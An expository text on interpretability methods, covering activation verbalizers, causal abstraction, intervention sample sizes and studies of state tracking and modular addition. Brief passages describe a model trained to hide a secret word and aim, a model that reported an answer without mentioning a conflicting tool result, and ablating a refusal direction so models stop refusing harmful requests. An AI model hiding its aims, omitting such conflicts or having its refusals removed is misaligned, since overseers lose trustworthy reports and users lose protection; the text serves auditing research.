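Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, reply that training favors some solutions over others. They note that function and representation are no longer independent when the linear networks are trained with a penalty on large weights. Braun and colleagues found something similar for networks that have to tolerate random noise in their weights. The best solutions then have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations, and differ only by rotations and reflections. Requiring networks to tolerate noisy inputs or do well on new data does not have this effect.

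Noise in the weights adds error that grows with the sum of the squares of the hidden activations and output weights. In the earlier example, that sum is 3² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 12 for the original network and 6² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 2² = 40.5 for the rescaled one, so the original is more robust to this noise.

Hidden units can reveal which of two algorithms a network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell describe a network that sorts four points into two classes. In two dimensions the classes alternate around a circle, like the even and odd remainders, so no straight line separates them. A third coordinate separates them by a distance Δ. The trained network relies on that coordinate and uses two hidden units if Δ is large, but uses four, one for each point, if Δ is small. Both solutions classify every point correctly.

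This is consistent with the skull experiment, where the two networks came from completely different search processes. Convergence is most plausible between networks with the same architecture and similar training. Even then, the networks might run different procedures, because their later layers could use the same representation in different ways.

### Translating activations into text

An ordinary probe looks only for what the auditor chose in advance. Some newer tools describe activations in words, so they may reveal possibilities the auditor had not considered. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to make users guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle's answers revealed both the word and the model's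 aim.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a pair of language models. One turns a list of activations h into a description z, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is R(z), training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The trained pairs recovered between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

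In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined two rival procedures, copying a result and calculating it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that stored answer. A separate method that traces how internal features contribute to an output supported this account. This check was important because the descriptions often contain false claims, even about the text the model has just read. The researchers therefore put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

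A description may also be correct without revealing anything about the model's processing. The tool might reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, or draw on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier tools on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the tools averaged 64% and 38%, and the same model scored 64% when it was given only the text. In another experiment, when a tool had information that the model under study lacked, it tended to report that information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also gives text reconstruction as a reason such tools are hard to evaluate.

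Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model's activations contain but the model does not report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its activations than when it saw the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test would show little about a model that capable.

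Descriptions of reasoning are less dependable. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* reports a test on maths problems that models solved without writing out any steps. Its conclusion on whether openly available tools could reveal those steps was "possibly, but definitely not reliably". Longer training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing found that, after early gains, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem even as reconstructions kept improving.

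Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could explain a wrong answer. They marked an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question as correct, then removed the mark to see whether the model's answer changed. Descriptions became somewhat better at identifying the answers that depended on the mark, but only early in training, and improvements to the tool made little difference. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They cite another study in which several such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor can instead edit the prompt and run the model again, or change the activations directly.

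## Intervening on internal activations

A network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. It might add the first two and then the third, the last two and then the first, or the outer two and then the middle one. All three procedures give the same output for all 1,000 possible inputs, but each computes a different intermediate sum. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, can test which intermediate sum the network uses.

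### Swapping an intermediate total

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose an auditor thinks that a group of activations, L, holds the total of the first two numbers. That total is 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. The auditor reruns the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activations at L with those from the run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 9 to the remaining 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6.

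The rival procedures also predict 12. If L holds the total of the last two numbers, the network adds 1 to 11, and if L holds the total of the outer two, it adds 2 to 10. Each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them raises the answer by 6. If the activations come from a run on 4, 9, 5 instead, each procedure predicts a different answer.

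| What L holds | Output on 1, 2, 3 after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| First number + second number | 4 + 9 + 3 = 16 |
| Second number + third number | 1 + 9 + 5 = 15 |
| First number + third number | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| All three numbers added up | 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One swap could give the predicted answer by luck, so the auditor repeats the test on many of the million possible pairs of runs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is 100% across all pairs, and a similar test finds where the network keeps the third number, then "add the first two, then the third" is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that intervening on the network's parts has the same effects as matching interventions on the simpler procedure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use causal abstraction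 as a common language for many methods of studying networks, including activation patching.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in tricky ways. A network built on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and its activations partly matched a procedure that compares corresponding phrases and then combines the results. A simpler network was right 46% of the time, and its activations showed no such match.

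### Totals spread over several units

A network may spread the total of the first two numbers across several units. Suppose that p is this total, z is the third number, and two units hold p + z and p − z. The network outputs the value of the first unit. The average of the two units is p, and half their difference is z. On 1, 2, 3 the activations are (6, 0), and on 4, 9, 5 they are (18, 8). If the auditor changes p from 3 to 13 and keeps z at 3, the activations become (16, 10) and the output is 16, as the hypothesis predicts. Copying only the first unit from the second run into the first gives 18, which could wrongly suggest that the network never forms p separately.

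*Distributed alignment search*, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations automatically. It is the method Sasaki and colleagues used on comparisons of length and mass. The new activations are

h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base),

where h_base and h_source are the activations from the two runs, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, R has one row, (1/√2, 1/√2), and the formula gives (6, 0) + (10, 10) = (16, 10). Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The search therefore optimises the same score that later counts as evidence, so the auditor needs to check it on pairs of runs that the search did not use.

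In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this search to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the full total. In the layers between, the total of each pair of numbers fitted some of the swaps but not all. The total of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

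The hypothesis that a layer holds the full total predicted the output perfectly at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything. Swapping in enough activations from another run carries over everything that affects the answer, so the network outputs that run's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it fits regardless of the order in which the network adds.

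They also point out that partial fits are hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps work as predicted, the hypothesis may be mostly right or completely misleading. They address this by letting the hypothesised procedure vary with the input, much as Siegler's children used different strategies for different sums. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination of two hypotheses fitted perfectly on 88% of inputs, although neither hypothesis alone did so on even half. However, they assigned inputs to each hypothesis after seeing which swaps had worked, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the groups in advance.

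### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Would a perfect score at least identify the procedure? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as

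(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

They tried both common strategies for explaining a network. In the first, which they call "where-then-what", the researcher finds a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed, and then works out what each unit in it does. In the second, "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and uses swaps to look for activations that behave like its intermediate steps.

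In the XOR network, 85 different circuits gave the right answer every time. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or 45,543 in all. Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from algorithms. They tested only two candidates, and both passed the swap test perfectly. The two algorithms together matched the network in 159 different ways, even after the researchers removed redundant matches.

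As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit algorithms to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

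These counts overstate how many different algorithms the evidence allows. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Some interpretations may also be rough descriptions of a single process. For example, a unit might add the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2. The unit computes "A or B" if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", and "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5. Both readings fit, but the more informative description, that the unit adds, was not on the list of logical steps. Still, two distinct algorithms passed the swap test in the same network, so a perfect score does not guarantee a unique answer.

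Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the explanations only have to predict or control behaviour. It matters to an auditor when the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in untested situations. The auditor should then look for an input or a swap where the predictions differ, as with 4, 9, 5 in the sum.

Large language models seem to have the same problem, at least with circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with identical functions in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable analysis choices affect which circuit is found, and that the circuits it found were not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, and found that alternative circuits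 were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Mappings that make almost any algorithm fit

Distributed alignment search only looks for linear directions in the activations. Networks can also store information in more complicated ways, like the network that kept its count on a circle, where a linear probe could not separate even from odd. Such cases are a reason to allow non-linear mappings between activations and the steps of an algorithm. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that performs the task.

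In the three-number sum, for example, suppose the network adds the last two numbers first, but the auditor tests whether it computes the total of the first two. The mapping translates the activations into a new set of variables, the auditor replaces one of these with its value from a second input, and the mapping translates the result back into activations. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can in effect identify both inputs, look up what the auditor's algorithm would output after the swap, and return activations that make the network give that answer. The swap then works perfectly even though the network never computes the total of the first two numbers, because the mapping has done the sum instead.

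The proof requires the inputs to be countable, as all possible texts are, and different inputs to produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must also be able to produce every possible output, and the network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

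Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such mappings. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a key to", where the next word should be "Ana". The candidate algorithm identifies the giver and outputs the other person's name. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm fitted Pythia language models almost perfectly, including untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

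Researchers usually reply that the mapping must be constrained. Sutter and colleagues say linear mappings may be advisable when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they give no general rule for other cases. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using established linguistic rules to limit which structures researchers look for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot stretch the activations. Choosing how much to constrain the mapping involves the same trade-off as choosing how flexible to make a probe.

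An auditor can also test a mapping on new names, since one that captures how a model tracks givers should work for names it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. Another check is to run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy just as well, the fit is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

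### Linear mappings can mislead as well

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings are not always safe either. In a hypothetical model, one activation, g, records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1) but has no effect on the next word. Another activation, n, determines the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1, so the verb is "is".

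The auditor can also describe the same activations by g and v = n − 2g. For "the man", v = −1 + 2 = 1. If the auditor replaces g with the value for "the woman" and leaves v alone, then n = v + 2g = 1 + 2 = 3, and the verb changes to "are". This wrongly suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, because the choice of variables has tied g, an unused activation, to n, which controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found one for this gender rule in Pythia-1b, using a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

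A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when the rule is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does the same, replacing its carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a carry, but the slightly more flexible mapping succeeded.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the two directions the mapping had found. Accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relies on these directions, even though changing them can change the answer. This is strong evidence against a genuine carry, though not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of mapping could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. An auditor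 can use both checks, deleting the supposed variable and trying to fit an absurd rule with the same kind of mapping.

### When behaviour gives no evidence at all

An auditor with a suitable intervention still needs to know how many trials to run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general answer, starting with two small networks that an auditor cannot distinguish by their outputs.

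Each network has four units that are on or off and update together. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the experimenter reads the output after two updates. In the recurrent network, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on, but units make mistakes and are right only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. After two updates, the input has reached the output by three routes, and the starting state of every other unit has reached it by two. Only odd or even matters, so the pairs cancel and just the input is left. The output matches the input unless an odd number of the four steps involved go wrong, which gives a probability of

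(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) / 2 ≈ 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1.

The other network is a feed-forward chain, with no loops. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is right 69.7% of the time. The output is unit 3, which matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The two networks therefore have the same input-output law at this delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read this output can tell them apart. He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network with the same law. The two networks can still differ at another delay, so this equivalence is narrower than matching outputs at all times.

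Recording unit 2 after one update distinguishes the two networks. In the chain, unit 2 usually copies the input. In the recurrent network, it also depends on units 3 and 4, and when exactly one of those starts on, it usually shows the opposite of the input. Even with a 10% recording error, the expected evidence for the right network reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Nearly all the evidence from unit 2 comes from starting states in which units 3 and 4 differ, so using only these diagnostic inputs would reduce the 17 trials for unit 2 alone to about nine.

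Seeing only part of a network's internals can be as uninformative as seeing only its outputs. He and colleagues chose this pair because the networks differ in integrated information, which is a measure of how far a system works as a whole and comes from a theory of consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. In a related example where one of four units goes unrecorded, values from 0 to 1.13 bits fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

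### How many interventions a claim needs

The number of trials depends on how easily the experiment can rule out networks for which the claim is false. He and colleagues define the information distance as

D* = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_a ‖ P′_a).

Each a is an experiment that can be run, such as a particular swap, and w_a is the share of trials that use it. P_a is the distribution of results for the real network, and P′_a is the distribution for θ′, a network that would make the claim false. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial favouring the real network over θ′. D* is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out (the "inf", or greatest lower bound), using the best mix of experiments (the "max").

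If D* is zero, no amount of data can reliably establish the claim. If it is positive, any test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, and that confirms false claims with probability at most α, needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where the logarithm is natural. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.0 / 0.01, or about 300 interventions. He and colleagues also describe a test that approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

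Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain group of units makes the network give the other run's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, the closest false alternative has a rate of 90%, and

D* = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167,

so the auditor needs at least 179 swaps. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. When the rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap makes the test about four times as expensive.

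### Auditing trained networks

He and colleagues used this to measure circuit size, which they define as the smallest number of components that must be swapped to get the other run's answer more than 90% of the time. The components are hidden units in small networks and attention heads, which move information from one token to another, in language models. The small networks were trained to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and the language models were tested on naming the person who receives something, as in the sentence about Ana and Ben.

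| Networks | Accuracy on the task | Circuit size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 small recurrent networks | 100% | 2 units in ten, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small and five similar models | 98.9% to 99.8% | 3 heads in GPT-2 small, 2 in each of the others |
| Ten training runs of Pythia-160m | 91% to 99% | 1 head in two, 2 in four, 3 in three, between 3 and 5 in one |

The ten Pythia runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Circuits also changed during training without much effect on accuracy. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

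Researchers often estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds a threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this check wrongly accepted the circuit 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Chance alone can produce error rates this high. If the threshold is 90%, for example, a circuit that works on 89.5% of prompts will exceed it on a batch of 100 about 39% of the time. The test by He and colleagues, which keeps collecting evidence until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

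They then audited seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on naming the recipient, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. Each claim was that a circuit of a certain size is enough, which one working example can establish. Showing that nothing smaller works takes many more interventions, because it means ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

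### Circuit size is not the algorithm

The equally accurate networks in these results may run different algorithms, but the difference in circuit size doesn't show that they do. A network that keeps one copy of "odd or even" in two units could follow exactly the same steps as one that spreads it over four. Networks that run different algorithms can also pass the same test. Of the two counting machines described earlier, only the second keeps the remainder after division by four. But swapping the whole state between runs makes both machines give the answer for the other run's count, so both pass.

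These audits swap whole units or heads and use no trained mapping, so they avoid the problem with flexible mappings. But the guarantee covers only the stated claim, for the kind of prompts in the audit. To identify the algorithm, an auditor would have to choose claims that are true of one rival algorithm and false of another, such as that swapping a low remainder for a high one changes a later output.

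The same limit applies to refusals. He and colleagues used the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a direction. In 120 to 200 trials on each of five models, removing one such direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

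This shows that refusals depend on that direction, which the refusal rate alone could not show, but it does not show how the model decides to refuse. If the assistant that never deletes backup files has such a direction, either a fixed habit or a comparison of the consequences of deleting and refusing could activate it. Removing the direction would stop the refusals in both cases. To distinguish them, an auditor would have to intervene earlier, for instance on the activations that represent whether anyone will notice, and see whether the decision changes.

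## Two cases where behaviour and internals were compared on the same networks

Behaviour, probes and interventions can each mislead, so it helps to know whether they agree about the same network. They agree closely in a study of networks that track shuffled objects. Another study looked at networks that do modular addition, which is adding numbers as on a clock face. A later group re-examined those networks and disputed the claim that they run different algorithms.

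### Tracking shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of objects as they are rearranged. For example, three cups start in the order ABC, and the model has to give the new order after every rearrangement. They trained models on this task with three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and with five, which have 120. They mostly started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text, and gave it sequences of 100 rearrangements.

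The parity of the order is much easier to compute than the rest of it. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. Exchanging the first two cups takes one swap, so it is odd, while turning ABC into BCA takes two, so it is even. The parity of the current order depends only on how many odd rearrangements there have been, not on when they came. Three of the six orders are even and three are odd, so a model that computes only the parity still has three orders to choose from.

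Li and colleagues considered four procedures that a model might use:

- The sequential procedure applies one more rearrangement in each layer. A 12-layer model would run out of layers after 13 rearrangements.
- The parallel procedure finds the answer within a fixed number of layers, however long the series is. Such a procedure exists for three objects, but for five the number of layers probably has to grow with the length.
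- The associative procedure combines neighbouring blocks. The first layer combines rearrangements into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2^7 is 128.
- The parity-associative procedure works out the parity in a few early layers and finds the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

To distinguish them by patching, Li and colleagues used pairs of series that differ only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on series 2, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from series 1. If D is the log-probability of the answer to series 1 minus that of the answer to series 2, the effect of the patch is

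(D_patched − D_2) / (D_1 − D_2).

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the answer to series 1, and 0 means that it did nothing.

The procedures differ in how many positions the patch has to cover. When the associative procedure runs on a series of eight rearrangements, the second position holds the first two combined after layer 1. The final answer depends on the first rearrangement only through that position, so the patch has to cover two positions. After layer 2 it has to cover four, and after layer 3 all eight, because the last position then holds the complete answer.

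| Procedure | Positions to patch after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Orders a probe can read | Parities a probe can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 2, 3, 4 | One more with each layer | The same, or none |
| Parallel | 1 until the model finds the answer, then 8 | All, from a fixed layer | All, from a fixed layer |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | Twice as many with each layer | The same, or none |
| Parity-associative | 2, 4, 8 if both answers have the same parity; otherwise 8 once the model has the parity | Twice as many with each layer | All, from an early layer |

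### Three kinds of evidence that agree

Li and colleagues found two types of model, one matching the associative procedure and the other the parity-associative one. They found no sign of the sequential or parallel procedures. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different types.

Probing and patching always agreed on a model's type. A linear probe could read the parity from early layers in the parity type, but only at the final layer or not at all in the associative type. Patches that covered too few positions in the parity type produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected. The methods did not agree exactly on depth, since probes suggested that the parity computation was complete by about layer 2 and patching pointed to layers 3 to 5.

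The parity models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd rearrangements, which a model needs to do to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of series lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd rearrangements than to even ones. With three objects, the best head scored 90% in a parity model and 3% in an associative one. With five objects, the scores were 84% and 6%.

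An auditor can also tell a model's type from its answers, if the series is long enough. Both types were almost perfect up to some length and then got worse quickly. In the associative type, accuracy on the exact order and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In the parity type, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full order was already wrong. If the right order is ABC, such a model might answer BCA, which has the right parity, but would rarely answer BAC. The auditor can check this without looking inside the model, because the parity can be calculated from the answer.

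Short series don't work for this test. Li and colleagues trained five models on gradually longer series. After training on series of 25 rearrangements, all five gave the right order and parity at that length. The types separated only at 50, where the associative models handled the extra length and the parity models did not. Series just beyond the length a model can handle are therefore good diagnostic inputs.

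Li and colleagues also studied what determines which algorithm a model learns. Model size made little difference. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly. Training a model to predict parity before giving it the full task made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. In these experiments, they identified the algorithm from behaviour early in training, without waiting for the full probing and patching patterns. The results therefore depend on behaviour and internals agreeing, and do not further test whether they do.

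### What the agreement leaves open

Li and colleagues stress that the patterns in the table are necessary but not sufficient signs of each procedure, so a model that shows the associative pattern might still run something else. The evidence is strongest against the sequential and parallel procedures, because their patterns did not appear.

The description of the parity-associative procedure also does not specify how the model combines the information other than parity. With three objects, the final activations for the six orders form a triangular prism. One triangular face holds the even orders and the other holds the odd orders, and each edge between the faces joins an even order to an odd one. These pairings varied from model to model. Two parity models may therefore split the problem differently after finding the parity, and an auditor who cared about that level of detail might say they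 run different algorithms.

A model can also track partial answers other than parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and tested them on series too long to track exactly. A model that gets the parity right and guesses the rest should find the exact order of three objects a third of the time and of four objects a twelfth of the time, or 8.33%. When the transformers got the parity right, their accuracy was 33.32% to 33.39% for three objects and 8.30% to 8.36% for four.

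The same reasoning works when every rearrangement of four objects is even, so the 12 possible orders all have the same parity. One transformer instead sorted the orders into three classes of four. It chose the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact order 24.98% of the time, close to the quarter expected from choosing at random within the class. A model that tracked the order perfectly on a quarter of the series and failed on the rest could have the same exact-order accuracy. But this transformer gave almost equal probabilities to the four orders in the right class, which rules out that explanation.

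Zhang and Li also ran a test that needs no access to activations. They shuffled the earlier rearrangements within each series. When a series was too long for the transformers to track exactly, shuffling barely changed their probabilities. This is consistent with the transformers using only quantities that don't depend on order, such as parity.

Zhang and Li then checked one such conclusion by intervening on recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each input. Five objects have 60 possible orders when only even rearrangements are allowed. Partway through training, six networks reached an accuracy of about one third. Their mistakes suggested that they were tracking the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible orders. Zhang and Li looked for the directions in the stored state that carried these positions, and found three in four of the networks and seven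 in the other two. When they swapped only those directions between two runs, 90.0% to 99.9% of the next 50 predictions followed the positions from the other run. When they swapped everything else instead, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions still followed the original positions. The swaps confirmed that the networks used the two objects' positions to make their predictions, as the mistakes had suggested.

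### The Clock and the Pizza

The second case is addition modulo 59, where sums wrap round at 59, so 49 + 20 gives 10. The networks in this debate answer all 3,481 (59²) possible questions correctly, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer solved this task by treating numbers as angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that similar networks could learn a quite different procedure. Both procedures begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point

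(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once, in order.

The Clock procedure adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

To score a possible answer c, it multiplies these coordinates by those of c and adds the results. The logit is

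cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers. Its coordinates are

x = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2),

y = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it is near the edge if the two numbers are close together on the circle and near the centre if they are almost opposite. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

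The network still has to double the half-angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. So |x| − |y| is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b)).

Measuring x and y along axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Scoring c as before gives the Pizza logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. With k = 1, the factor is |cos(π(a − b)/59)|. The correct answer is 10 for every pair in the table below.

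| Question | a − b | Clock logit for 10 | Pizza logit for 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 + 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 + 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 15 + 54 | 20, after wrapping round | 1 | 0.48 |
| 49 + 20 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

The factor also shrinks the logits of wrong answers, so in theory the right answer still has the highest logit. But with a factor of 0.03, a little noise can change the order. Networks reduce this risk by using several circles at once. Zhong and colleagues' main Pizza network used frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. At a difference of 29, their factors are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the first and third circles can make up for the weak second one.

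### Two ways to measure the difference

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. The first had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The second had ordinary trainable attention, which allows some multiplication. They proposed two measures to tell Pizza from Clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit is not explained by the difference a − b. It is the logit's typical variation among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation over all pairs. A perfect Pizza with one circle scores 0, because the difference completely determines the logit. A perfect Clock has no score, because its correct logits are all the same and the calculation would divide zero by zero. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with trainable attention scored 0.85.

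Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input points. Each gradient lists how much the logit changes as each coordinate of a point changes, and a score of 100% means that the two gradients always point the same way. In the Pizza procedure, only the midpoint matters, so moving either point has the same effect and the similarity is 100%. In the Clock procedure, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, almost exactly the Pizza value. The network with trainable attention scored 33.36%, which is closer to the Clock value of zero but still well above it.

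Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The supposed Pizza then got 32.8% of questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the numbers. The supposed Clock's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the supposed Pizza's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula's figure is high partly because the two formulas share a factor.

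When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the share of trainable attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a fairly narrow range. They thought that some networks in between might use both procedures, with different circles for each. They also found many networks that fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had arranged the numbers in circles, and the main comparison left out the rest.

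### The same disc in both networks

The result attracted attention because, if even small networks learn unrelated procedures for adding two numbers, what researchers discover in one large model may not help them understand another. It seemed to be a counterexample to the idea that networks trained on the same data find the same solution, as Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues explain in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*.

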